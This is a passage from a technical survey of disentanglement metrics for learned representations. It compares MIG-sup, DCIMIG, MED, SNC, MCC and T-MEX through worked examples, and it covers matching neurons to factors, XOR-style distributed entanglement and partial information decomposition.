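Two earlier metrics keep mutual information but take the gap down the columns. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) introduced MIG-sup as a supplement to MIG, because MIG does not change when several factors share a neuron. For each neuron, one divides its mutual information with every factor by that factor's entropy, and subtracts the second-largest result from the largest:

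MIG-sup = (1/J) Σ [I(z; v_first)/H(v_first) − I(z; v_second)/H(v_second)]

MIG-sup averages the gap over the J neurons that carry meaningful information. For z1 = 2·g1 + g2, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. In Mahon and colleagues' example, the first encoder scores 0. The second scores 0.059, because neuron 1 has a gap of 0 and neuron 2 has a gap of 0.119.

An ideal encoder scores 1 on both MIG and MIG-sup, and the 2020 paper plots models on both scores. MIG-sup alone is not enough because it sums over neurons, which leaves out any factor that no neuron holds. An encoder with two copies of colour and no shape therefore has a MIG-sup of 1. Julka and colleagues also object that MIG-sup ignores lost information, but they attribute this to dividing by the neuron's entropy. The published formula divides by the factor's entropy, so a neuron that carries little information does get a low score.

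MIG-sup also depends on which neurons count as meaningful. Suppose the perfect two-neuron encoder gains a third neuron that carries 0.05 bits about colour and none about shape. If that neuron counts, MIG-sup drops from 1 to (1 + 1 + 0.05)/3 = 0.68, even though the new neuron carries information about only one factor.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues had proposed DCIMIG a year earlier. They wanted a single number to reflect both of the definitions they had distinguished, and they were dissatisfied with both D and MIG. One of their objections to D concerns a neuron with an importance of 0.8 for one factor and 0.02 for each of ten others. They regard this neuron as well disentangled, but its D is only 0.60 because the many small shares add up to a large entropy.

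DCIMIG assigns each neuron to the factor it carries the most information about. The neuron's score is the amount of information it carries about that factor minus the amount it carries about the next highest factor. Each factor's score is the highest score among the neurons assigned to it, or 0 if there are none. DCIMIG is the sum of the factors' scores divided by the sum of their entropies.

The three-neuron table from the previous section had entries of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for colour, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for shape. DCIMIG matches neuron 1 to colour, with a gap of 0.8. It matches neurons 2 and 3 to shape, with gaps of 0.7 and 0.1, and counts only the larger gap. The score is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which happens to equal MIG. MIG-sup also counts the gap for neuron 3 and is 0.53.

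DCIMIG assigns each neuron to only one factor, so two factors cannot share a neuron. The encoder with z1 = 2·g1 + g2 scores 0. In Mahon and colleagues' example, DCIMIG rises from 0 to 0.059, as MIG-sup does. DCIMIG is another exception to their statement about all existing metrics.

However, DCIMIG ignores every neuron except the best one for each factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues acknowledge that it does not penalise entanglement in the other neurons. Their definition requires only that some subset of the neurons be disentangled and hold nearly all the information. DCIMIG also does not measure compactness. Julka and colleagues point out that it is still 1 when two neurons hold the same factor, as they do for shape in the three-neuron encoder from the first section.

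### Shared neurons in large representations

These leftover neurons matter when a representation has hundreds of them. Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022) studied encoders with 1,000 neurons in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, and negative-free methods do this without also pushing the representations of different images apart. Mahon and colleagues cite the study's appendix for a failing similar to the one they describe.

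The similarity is loose, because Cao and colleagues focus mainly on the number of neurons. In their appendix, they construct an encoder for two binary factors in which neuron 1 equals g1, neuron 2 equals g2, and every other neuron is shared, equal to the average of g1 and g2. They then assume that the predictor for each factor relies on that factor's own neuron and, half as much, on one randomly chosen shared neuron.

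With three neurons in total, both predictors use the only mixed neuron, so its own D is 0 and the overall D is 0.67. With 1,000 neurons, the two predictors almost never choose the same mixed neuron. Each mixed neuron that a predictor uses then seems to encode a single factor, and the expected D is above 0.999, although 998 of the neurons mix both factors. So D can miss hundreds of shared neurons when the predictors use only a few neurons, even though it detects a shared neuron in a small encoder. This result depends on the assumption about how predictors choose neurons, but gradient-boosted trees do tend to concentrate importance on a few neurons, as Cao and colleagues observed in their trained models.

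Their alternative is MED, short for mutual information based entropy disentanglement. It is computed like D, with two changes. The table contains mutual information, so no predictor can leave a neuron out. MED also divides each factor's row by its sum before comparing factors, so every factor has the same total weight.

For the second encoder in Mahon and colleagues' example, the row for colour becomes 1, 0 and the row for shape becomes 0.61, 0.39. Neuron 1 now has entries of 1 and 0.61, and its score is 0.04. Neuron 2 scores 1. MED weights these scores by 0.81 and 0.19, which gives 0.23, up from 0 for the first encoder.

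With two factors, the entropy should use logarithms to base 2, which gives the constructed encoder with 1,000 neurons an MED of 0.002. Cao and colleagues report 0.308 because they use natural logarithms for this example. With natural logarithms, a neuron split equally between two factors scores 0.307 instead of 0, so a thoroughly entangled encoder looks partly disentangled.

They also scored encoders with random, untrained weights. On dSprites, they compared one that had 1,000 neurons with a trained ten-neuron VAE (scores in per cent):

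| Encoder | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | D | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained VAE, 10 neurons | 81.5 | 58.6 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| Untrained encoder, 1,000 neurons | 82.7 | 61.4 | 19.8 | 3.8 |

The three older metrics all give higher scores to the untrained encoder. With so many neurons, a few are likely to respond mainly to one factor by chance, which is enough to raise the scores. MIG and SAP instead score large representations too low, because a second neuron usually carries nearly as much information as the first. On 3dshapes, an untrained encoder with ten neurons had a MIG of 6.7%, compared with 5.2% for a trained contrastive model with 1,000. The trained model had the higher MED score, at 6.0% compared with 2.9%.

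This second comparison is weaker evidence for MED than the first, because the contrastive model was not trained to be disentangled and may be no more disentangled than a model with random weights. Cao and colleagues also inspected latent traversals from six VAEs with MED scores between 15.2% and 61.2%. The models with higher scores had more neurons that changed only one factor. Six models is a small sample, but this check does not rely on another metric.

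MED has its own weakness because it divides each row by its sum. Suppose neuron 1 holds all the information about colour, neuron 2 holds only 0.01 bits about shape, and neither holds any information about the other factor. After the division, each row's only nonzero entry is 1, so MED is 1 even though the encoder has lost almost all the information about shape. MIG, MIG-sup and DCIMIG would all be 0.505.

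## Does forcing each factor onto its own neuron repair the score?

To prevent shared assignments, Mahon and colleagues match all the factors at once. Among the matchings f that use no neuron twice, they choose the one with the most mutual information in total:

maximise Σ I(v; f(v)), where f gives every factor v a different neuron

This one-to-one matching requires at least as many neurons as factors.

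### Solving a small table by hand

Suppose an encoder has three neurons and the images have three factors, each with two equally likely values. The mutual information, in bits, is:

| Factor | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shape | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Size | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Matching each factor separately, as MIG does, takes the largest entry in each row. It gives neuron 1 to both colour and shape, gives neuron 3 to size and leaves neuron 2 unused. There are six one-to-one matchings:

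| Colour | Shape | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.6 |
| neuron 1 | neuron 3 | neuron 2 | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| neuron 2 | neuron 1 | neuron 3 | 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.0 |
| neuron 2 | neuron 3 | neuron 1 | 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| neuron 3 | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| neuron 3 | neuron 2 | neuron 1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

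The best matching assigns colour to its second-best neuron because moving colour from neuron 1 to neuron 2 loses only 0.2 bits, while moving shape would lose 0.6. A simpler procedure would take the largest entry in the table, cross out its row and column, and repeat. That would assign colour to neuron 1 and reach only 1.6 bits.

With five factors and ten neurons there are 30,240 matchings, and the number grows very quickly from there. The Kuhn-Munkres algorithm, also called the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without listing them all. On this table it takes three steps:

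1. Replace each entry by how far it falls short of the largest entry in its row. Colour becomes 0, 0.2, 0.8, shape becomes 0, 0.6, 0.7, and size becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.
2. Subtract the smallest number in each column from the whole column. Only the column for neuron 2 changes, by 0.2, so colour is now 0, 0, 0.8, shape is 0, 0.4, 0.7, and size is 0.4, 0, 0.
3. Look for a set of zeros with one in each row and one in each column. Colour with neuron 2, shape with neuron 1 and size with neuron 3 is such a set.

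Every matching uses each column once, so step 2 lowers all six totals by the same amount and does not change which matching is best. No total can be below zero, so a matching made only of zeros must be the best. In harder tables, the zeros do not yet form a complete matching after step 2, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

Because the total is in bits, factors with many values influence the matching more. Suppose neuron 1 holds 2.0 bits about horizontal position in dSprites and 1.5 bits about shape, while neuron 2 holds 1.5 bits about position and 1.1 about shape. The matching assigns neuron 1 to position and neuron 2 to shape, because this totals 3.1 bits and the reverse totals 3.0. If we first divide each value by its factor's entropy, 5 bits for position and 1.58 for shape, neuron 1 goes to shape instead. Mahon and colleagues use mutual information without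 this division, but note that other measures of informativeness could replace it.

### Single-neuron classification

A matching is not yet a score. For that, Mahon and colleagues propose single-neuron classification, or SNC, which measures how accurately each factor can be read from its matched neuron alone. One sorts the neuron's values into as many bins as the factor has values, pairs each bin with one value, and counts how often the bin gives the right answer. If a is this accuracy,

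SNC = max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r))

Here r is the accuracy expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared frequencies of the factor's values. It is 1/2 for two equally common colours and 1/3 for the three shapes in dSprites. As before, the adjustment gives chance accuracy a score of 0 and perfect accuracy a score of 1. The encoder's score is the average over its factors.

In the example where neuron 1 predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, only one factor can be assigned neuron 1. If that factor is colour, it scores (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Shape is left with neuron 2, which is noise, and scores 0, so SNC, their average, is 0.25. When neuron 2 improves to 70% accuracy for shape, shape scores 0.4 and SNC rises to 0.45. If neuron 2 improves further to 100%, SNC climbs steadily to 0.75, without the dip that makes MIG misleading here.

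SNC also lowers the score of the encoder with z1 = 2·g1 + g2 and a noisy second neuron, which had a perfect MIG. But the new score depends on how the matching breaks a tie. Neuron 1 holds 1 bit about each factor, so it can be matched to either. If it is matched to g1, a cut in the middle of its four values separates the two values of g1 perfectly, and SNC is 0.5. If it is matched to g2, the same cut leaves both values of g2 equally common on each side, and SNC is 0. The matching uses mutual information, which counts any relationship, but SNC then scores the neuron using only two bins.

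The position of the cuts between bins can matter just as much, and Mahon and colleagues' 2023 definition does not specify it. Suppose a neuron takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the six sizes in dSprites, so its value identifies the size exactly. Six bins with equal numbers of images give an SNC of 1. Six bins of equal width put the three smallest sizes in the same bin, which lowers accuracy to 4/6 and SNC to 0.6.

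The adjustment for chance works best when a factor's values are equally common. If 90% of the images were blue and 10% yellow, r would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A neuron that never changed would put every image in the blue bin and be right 90% of the time, so it would score 0.44 despite carrying no information. The full dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D datasets avoid this problem because each factor's values are equally common.

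### A matched neuron can still hold a second factor

SNC checks whether the matched neuron holds its factor, but not what else it holds. Take the coloured shapes again, with colour and shape each coded as 0 or 1, and suppose that

neuron 1 = 2·colour + shape

neuron 2 = shape

One-to-one matching assigns neuron 1 to colour and neuron 2 to shape. Thresholding neuron 1 at 1.5 classifies colour without error, and neuron 2 gives shape directly. SNC is therefore a perfect 1, even though neuron 1 encodes both colour and shape.

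Some of the older scores detect this. MIG is 0.5, because each of the two neurons holds all the information about shape. With mutual information as the measure of importance, neuron 1 has a D of 0 and the encoder's overall D is 0.33. So SNC scores this encoder too high, just as MIG did the encoder with a single useful neuron.

Mahon and colleagues describe SNC as a stricter measure of what Ridgeway and Mozer call explicitness. Ridgeway and Mozer fit a linear classifier to all the neurons, so a factor can lie along any straight line through the representation, whereas SNC requires it to lie along the axis of a single neuron. Both measures still allow a neuron to hold more than one factor. Mahon and colleagues therefore also report neuron knockout, which measures how well a factor can be predicted from all the neurons except the one matched to it.

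### The mean correlation coefficient

One-to-one matching was already common in a neighbouring field, where researchers try to prove that a method recovers the true factors. Their usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, define it for N factors and N neurons as

MCC = (1/N) max Σ |corr(v, f(v))|

where the maximum is again over matchings f that use no neuron twice. The correlation can be Pearson's, which is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line, or Spearman's, which applies the same formula to ranks and so accepts any steadily rising or falling curve. Joshi and colleagues searched for conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two branches of this field. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used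 MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

MCC can be high for an entangled encoder even when the factors are independent. The encoder with neuron 1 = 2·colour + shape has an MCC of 0.95. Suppose two independent factors v1 and v2 have equal variance, and the neurons are v1 + v2 and v1 − v2. Each neuron then depends equally on both factors, but MCC is still 0.71.

### When the factors are correlated

Joshi and colleagues included MCC in their tests on artificial encoders. They also derived a formula for two factors with correlation ρ, each scaled to a variance of 1. Let the neurons be

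z1 = v1 + ε·v2

z2 = ε·v1 + v2

where ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the other factor leaks into each neuron. The correlation between each factor and its matched neuron is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, MCC for this pair is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.94 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. The encoder is the same in every case, and each neuron still includes the other factor at half strength. MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1, and its lowest value is 0.87, at ρ = −0.5.

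MCC rises because v1 and v2 become hard to tell apart. If taller people in a dataset are nearly always heavier, a neuron that mixes height and weight will correlate strongly with height. That correlation describes the data accurately, but it is poor evidence that the neuron encodes height alone, and it would be weaker in a dataset where height and weight were unrelated.

An encoder can even lose information with little effect on MCC. If both neurons equal v1 + v2, the difference between v1 and v2 can't be recovered from them. MCC is then √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the factors, so it is still 0.97 when ρ is 0.9. One-to-one matching does not prevent this high score, because it matches each factor to a different neuron even when the neurons have identical values.

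Yao and colleagues had already criticised MCC for accepting linear mixtures, but they overstated the problem by claiming that a linearly mixed encoder gets the maximum score of 1. By Joshi and colleagues' formula, MCC reaches 1 only in the limit where the mixed factors are perfectly correlated.

In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, MCC for linearly mixed encoders rose as high as 0.97. D had the opposite problem, falling close to zero even when the encoder mixed the factors only moderately, so it could not distinguish a mixed encoder that kept all the information from a useless one.

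### When factors are missing

Joshi and colleagues next removed neurons from an encoder that had perfectly represented ten independent factors, each in its own neuron. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one neuron was left. R², computed with a predictor that used all the remaining neurons, fell roughly in proportion to the number of factors retained.

This failure comes from how the metrics handle unequal numbers of neurons and factors. With one neuron and ten factors, only one pair can be formed, and the metrics average over pairs. If the nine unmatched factors counted as zeros, MCC would be 0.1. The result also depends on the other nine neurons being absent. If the encoder had kept ten neurons and filled nine with noise, each factor would have to be matched, and MCC would again be close to 0.1 in a large sample. SNC would also be about 0.1, since it averages over factors.

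The paper's claims about D contradict each other. In the overview, D is perfect even with nine of ten factors missing, and an appendix contains a proof that D approaches 1 in large samples. But according to the caption of the plot of scores against the number of retained factors, D declines steadily.

The proof assumes that a missing factor has almost no importance in the table, because no neuron helps to predict it. That is reasonable for a lasso, which shrinks useless weights to zero. Many libraries for tree-based predictors, however, rescale each predictor's importances to add up to 1, even if the predictor has learnt only noise. A missing factor then counts as much as any other:

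- With nine factors retained, each neuron has an importance of 1 for its own factor and about 1/9 for the missing one, which gives a D of 0.86.
- With one factor retained, all ten predictors can use only the one remaining neuron, so D is 0.

Each statement could therefore be true of a different implementation, and the paper refers to both lasso and tree-based predictors. D is reliably unaffected by missing factors only if the importances are unscaled.

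An encoder can omit a factor without losing information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit whose factors are current, resistance and voltage. Voltage is current times resistance, so an encoder that represents current and resistance loses nothing by omitting voltage. R² and D detected such redundancy when the omitted factor was a function of one retained factor, such as its cube. None of the scores detected it when the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does.

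### When the neurons are noise

A matching can also give a high score when the neurons carry no information about the factors. Joshi and colleagues filled the neurons with random numbers unrelated to any factor, so a good metric should have returned about 0. MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many neurons as samples and as many neurons as factors.

Two unrelated variables rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. With n samples, it is typically about 1/√n in size, above or below zero. The matching then looks for the largest of these accidental correlations. If there are m neurons to choose from, the best one for a given factor has an average correlation of about

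√(2 log m / n)

with the natural logarithm. When there are many more neurons than factors, the factors seldom compete for the same neuron, so MCC is close to this value. Joshi and colleagues compare the formula with the scores they observed:

| Neurons per sample, m/n | Formula | Observed MCC for noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
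| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to approximations in the formula, but these seem too small to explain it. The values in the formula column correspond to ten neurons, so a ratio of 0.5 means 20 samples. With 20 samples, the best of ten accidental correlations averages about 0.42, and a one-to-one matching cannot score higher than giving every factor its best neuron. A score of 0.83 is about what we would expect from four samples. Joshi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data, here four samples, to test their predictors, so they may have computed MCC on those samples alone.

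They conclude that MCC is unreliable when m/n, the ratio of neurons to samples, is above roughly 0.1. The formula does not support a fixed cutoff, because it depends on m and n separately. At a ratio of 0.1, it gives 0.21 for ten neurons and 100 samples but only 0.02 for 4,096 neurons and 40,960 samples. It also gives 0.02 for ten neurons and 10,000 images, a plausible size for a test on dSprites. Noise is therefore mainly a problem when there are few samples.

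Their other, more dependable recommendation is to compute the same metric on a random encoder with the same numbers of neurons, factors and samples before interpreting a score. If the random encoder has an MCC of 0.4, a trained encoder's 0.5 is weak evidence of disentanglement. The same check is useful for SNC, because its adjustment for chance accounts for lucky guesses from one neuron but not for choosing the best of many neurons on the same images used for scoring.

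### Testing with the other factors held fixed

When factors are correlated, a neuron can appear to encode one factor only because it encodes another. Yao and colleagues address this with a score called test-based measurement exclusivity (T-MEX). For each neuron and factor, they test whether the neuron still carries information about the factor once all the other factors are known.

In the earlier fruit example, a neuron that encodes only the type of fruit also helps to predict colour. Among apples alone, however, it does not help to distinguish red from green, so T-MEX would not count it as encoding colour.

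T-MEX compares two tables. The first is the expected table, with a 1 where a neuron should encode a factor and a 0 elsewhere. The second has a 1 wherever a statistical test detects a dependence between a neuron and a factor, and a 0 elsewhere. The score is the number of entries that differ between the tables, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Even a perfect encoder can produce a few differences from the expected table by chance. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and always detects a real dependence, the score averages at most 0.05 times the number of zeros in that table. With three factors and three neurons, the table has six zeros, so the average score is at most 0.3.

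Yao and colleagues tried T-MEX on simulated data in which one learned variable should encode only the first of three related factors. They compared a well-trained model, an undertrained one and a deliberately corrupted one, made by mixing the other two factors into the well-trained model's output. These are the averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for factor 1 | R² for factor 2 | R² for factor 3 |
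|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained model has R² values of 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two factors, even though it doesn't encode them. The corrupted model does encode them, yet its R² values for them are lower. T-MEX ranks the two models correctly. The expected table has two zeros, so a perfect model should score at most about 0.1 on average, and the well-trained model's 0.12 is close to that. The corrupted model failed both tests in every dataset.

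Yao and colleagues acknowledge that T-MEX's reliability depends on the choice of statistical test. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, it stayed near its best value for a perfectly disentangled encoder, however strongly the factors were correlated. But it returned no value for small samples, and they recommend using at least about 500 samples. They also rate it as only partly resistant to noise, and as failing when factors are missing or neurons outnumber factors.

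T-MEX also doesn't measure how strong a dependence is. Suppose two neurons each hold their own factor and a faint trace of the other. With enough data, the tests will detect both traces, and T-MEX will be 2, the same as for two neurons that mix the factors equally. T-MEX also needs an expected table of which neuron should hold which factor. Training a VAE without labels doesn't provide this table, so a researcher would have to match neurons to factors before running the tests.

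## How can information spread over several neurons go unseen?

One-to-one matching stops two factors from sharing a neuron, but it does not check whether other neurons also encode a matched factor. Most metrics check for this by testing the other neurons one at a time. Mahon and colleagues identify such individual testing as the second flaw in disentanglement metrics, because several neurons can encode a factor together even if none of them carries information about it alone. They call this kind of encoding distributed entanglement.

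*Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with two invented words. "Grue" things are green by day and blue by night, and "bleen" things are the reverse. Knowing only that an object is grue, or only that it is daytime, isn't enough to tell whether the object looks green at the moment, but someone who knows both facts can tell.

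The mathematical version is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If both digits are fair coin tosses, then even when you know one of them, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### A third neuron that looks empty

Let g1 be colour (0 for blue, 1 for yellow) and g2 be shape (0 for a square, 1 for a circle), independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The encoder has three neurons:

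z1 = g1, z2 = g2, z3 = g1 XOR g2

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Among the images that set neuron 3 to 1, half are yellow and half are circles. The same is true of the images that set it to 0, so neuron 3 carries no information about either colour or shape. But neurons 2 and 3 together determine colour. When neuron 3 is 1, the image is yellow if neuron 2 indicates a square and blue if it indicates a circle. In the same way, neurons 1 and 3 together determine shape.

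The encoder therefore stores each factor twice, once in its own neuron and once across the other two. Setting neuron 1 to 0 would not erase colour, because colour could still be fully recovered from the other two neurons.

In bits, the mutual information is:

| Factor | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | The two neurons other than the factor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

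MIG uses only the three single-neuron columns. Both gaps are 1 − 0 = 1, so MIG is 1. SNC is also 1, because it predicts each factor from its matched neuron. The FactorVAE score is 100%, since neuron 1 varies least when colour is fixed and neuron 2 varies least when shape is fixed. The modularity score is also perfect once a researcher discards neuron 3 as empty.

Two of the scores described earlier, IRS and T-MEX, do detect neuron 3's dependence on colour and shape. With colour held at blue, changing a square to a circle moves neuron 3 through its whole range, and so does changing the colour with shape held fixed. Neuron 3 therefore has an IRS of 0, and the average over the three neurons is 0.67. Neuron 3 also reveals colour perfectly among squares and shape among blue objects, so T-MEX counts two unexpected dependences. Both scores take the factors together, but they are still computed one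 neuron at a time.

### What a probe uses and what it could have used

DCI can miss the copy even though its predictors, often called probes, receive all the neurons at once. Suppose the probe for colour uses only neuron 1 and the probe for shape uses only neuron 2. Both are always right, so informativeness is 1. Each probe uses one neuron and no neuron is used by both, so D and C are also 1.

Another pair of probes could be just as accurate while reading colour from neurons 2 and 3, and shape from neurons 1 and 3. If each probe relied equally on its two neurons, the importances would be:

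| Factor | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neurons 1 and 2 each matter for one factor, but neuron 3, which has half the total importance, matters equally for both. D drops to 0.5 and C to 0.37, although the encoder and accuracy are unchanged. Importances measure only the information a probe used, which may be less than what was available to it.

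A lasso would always select neurons 1 and 2, because it predicts from a weighted sum of neuron values and no such sum can compute XOR. Mahon and colleagues point out that linear probes miss this kind of entanglement, but they leave open what nonlinear probes would do. For this encoder, the result depends on how the nonlinear probe is built. A decision tree that considers every neuron at each split uses neuron 1 to predict colour and then needs no other neuron, so D stays at 1.

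A random forest can behave differently if each split may use only one neuron, chosen at random. A third of its trees for colour start with neuron 1 and finish immediately. The others start with neuron 2 or 3, which doesn't help by itself, and then finish with either of the two remaining neurons. If each neuron gets credit for the errors that its splits remove, the average importances for colour are 2/3 for neuron 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. With the corresponding values for shape, D is 0.23 and C is 0.21. This forest detects the second copy because the best neuron is often unavailable for a split.

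A perfect DCI score is stronger evidence of disentanglement when there are as many neurons as factors. *DCI-ES* proves that in this case, if D and C are both 1, the table of importances pairs neurons and factors one to one. If prediction is also perfect and the measure of importance is suitable, each neuron is a relabelled version of one factor. The proof does not cover the XOR encoder, which has three neurons for two factors.

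### A little noise can change the result

Now suppose that neuron 1 is wrong 10% of the time, at random, while neurons 2 and 3 stay exact. Neuron 1 then carries only 0.53 bits about colour, but neurons 2 and 3 together still carry the full bit. MIG falls to (0.53 + 1)/2 = 0.77, the same score as if neuron 3 were pure noise.

A probe for colour now has a reason to use the other neurons, provided it can compute XOR. The table compares three probes, all of which read shape from neuron 2:

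| Probe for colour | Accuracy for colour | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reads neuron 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Three-level tree, splits on neuron 1 first | 100% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear, reads neurons 2 and 3 equally | 100% | 0.31 | 0.68 |

In the middle row, the split on neuron 1 reduces the chance that two random images in the same branch differ in colour from 0.5 to 0.18. That is 64% of the possible reduction, so neuron 1 has an importance of 0.64. The table assumes that neurons 2 and 3 share the rest equally. To reach 100% accuracy, the tree must make a second split that improves nothing by itself but allows the third to help. A training algorithm that stops when no single split helps would stay at 90% and give the same D and C as the linear probe.

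The least accurate probe gives the encoder its best D and C. Comparing two encoders by DCI therefore also requires knowing how accurate the probes were. Even then, the result may depend on whether the probe happened to find the second copy.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, a way to describe such cases. It divides the information that two sources a and b carry about a factor v into four parts. Each source can be a single neuron or a group of neurons.

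- Unique information, U_a or U_b, is available from only one of the sources.
- Redundant information, R, is available from either source alone.
- Synergistic information, S, is available only from both sources together.

The parts must add up to the ordinary mutual information:

I(a; v) = R + U_a

I(b; v) = R + U_b

I(a, b; v) = R + U_a + U_b + S

For a factor worth 1 bit, the simplest cases are:

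| Sources | I(a; v) | I(b; v) | I(a, b; v) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is a copy of v, b is noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | U_a = 1 |
| a and b are both copies of v | 1 | 1 | 1 | R = 1 |
| v = a XOR b | 0 | 0 | 1 | S = 1 |

The three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R, so mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain why comparing the whole with the sum of its parts is not enough to find synergy. In the XOR encoder, the three neurons carry 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 bit about colour separately and 1 bit together. The difference is zero because the redundancy and the synergy cancel.

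If none of the parts can be negative, the equations still set limits on redundancy:

max(0, I(a; v) + I(b; v) − I(a, b; v)) ≤ R ≤ min(I(a; v), I(b; v))

In all three cases in the table, the two limits are equal, so every nonnegative definition gives the same answer. In other cases the limits can be far apart. Suppose colour has four equally likely values, written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one neuron holds the first digit while another holds the second. Each neuron carries 1 bit and the pair carries 2 bits, so redundancy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

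Williams and Beer's definition gives a redundancy of 1 bit. For each colour, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two neurons provide, and here both always provide 1 bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objects to this definition. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues explain in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) that the neurons provide different information, even though the amounts are equal. On that view, redundancy is 0. The definition that Ehrlich and colleagues use gives 0.415 bits.

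*Quantifying unique information* (2013) takes another approach, based on whether a source is ever useful for a decision. A neuron has unique information if there is some bet that a person who sees that neuron can win more often than a person who sees only the other neuron. A bet on the first digit of the colour is one example, so the neuron that holds this digit has unique information.

These disagreements are common. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares several definitions on one small example. Some count all the information from a single source as redundant, others count all of it as unique, and one gives a negative value for redundancy.

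With three or more sources, the difficulties go beyond choosing a definition. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reconsidering unique information* that the decision-based definition cannot extend to more than two sources without allowing negative parts. Matthias and colleagues generalise a related proof whose main example is the XOR encoder, with the whole image as the target instead of one factor. Each of the three neurons carries 1 bit about the image, but together they carry only 2, so at least two must overlap. However, any two of them are independent and together identify the image, like the two digits of the four-valued colour. If independent digits share no information, then no two of these neurons can overlap, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

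Avoiding the contradiction requires accepting negative parts, saying that independent digits share information, or letting the answer depend on how the images are labelled.

The number of parts also grows quickly, from four for two sources to 18 for three, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) keeps the number at four by treating one neuron as the first source and all the other neurons together as the second.

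### The redundancy that MIG rewards

When neuron 1 is one source and neurons 2 and 3 together are the other, each source carries 1 bit about colour, and the two combined also carry only 1 bit. Given the limits, redundancy must be exactly 1 bit, so neuron 1 has no unique information about colour, even though its MIG gap is perfect.

Tokui and Sato explain this by rewriting the gap. If a is the best neuron for a factor and b is the second best, the redundant part cancels:

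I(a; v) − I(b; v) = U_a − U_b

Here U_a is unique only in comparison with b. It can include information that the remaining neurons also hold, as long as b doesn't hold it alone. The amount of redundancy that MIG counts in the encoder's favour is

R(a, all other neurons) − R(a, b)

Changing neuron 3 while neurons 1 and 2 stay as they are gives three different results for colour:

| Neuron 3 | Redundancy between neuron 1 and the second-best neuron | Redundancy between neuron 1 and all others | MIG gap for colour |
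|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour XOR shape | 0 | 1 | 1 |

MIG fully penalises an ordinary copy but gives the XOR copy the same gap as noise. Tokui and Sato's metric, UniBound, compares the best neuron with all the others together. Mahon and colleagues' neuron knockout applies a similar idea using trained probes.

### A spread second copy or a factor held only jointly

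If we delete neuron 1 from the XOR encoder, neurons 2 and 3 still determine colour, but no single neuron holds it. The original encoder has a spread second copy of colour, whereas this smaller one holds colour only jointly. Mahon and colleagues' description of distributed entanglement covers both, but metrics treat them very differently:

| Score | Spread second copy: neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Colour held only jointly: neurons 2 and 3 |
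|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0.5 |
| SNC | 1 | 0.5 |
| DCIMIG | 1 | 0.5 |
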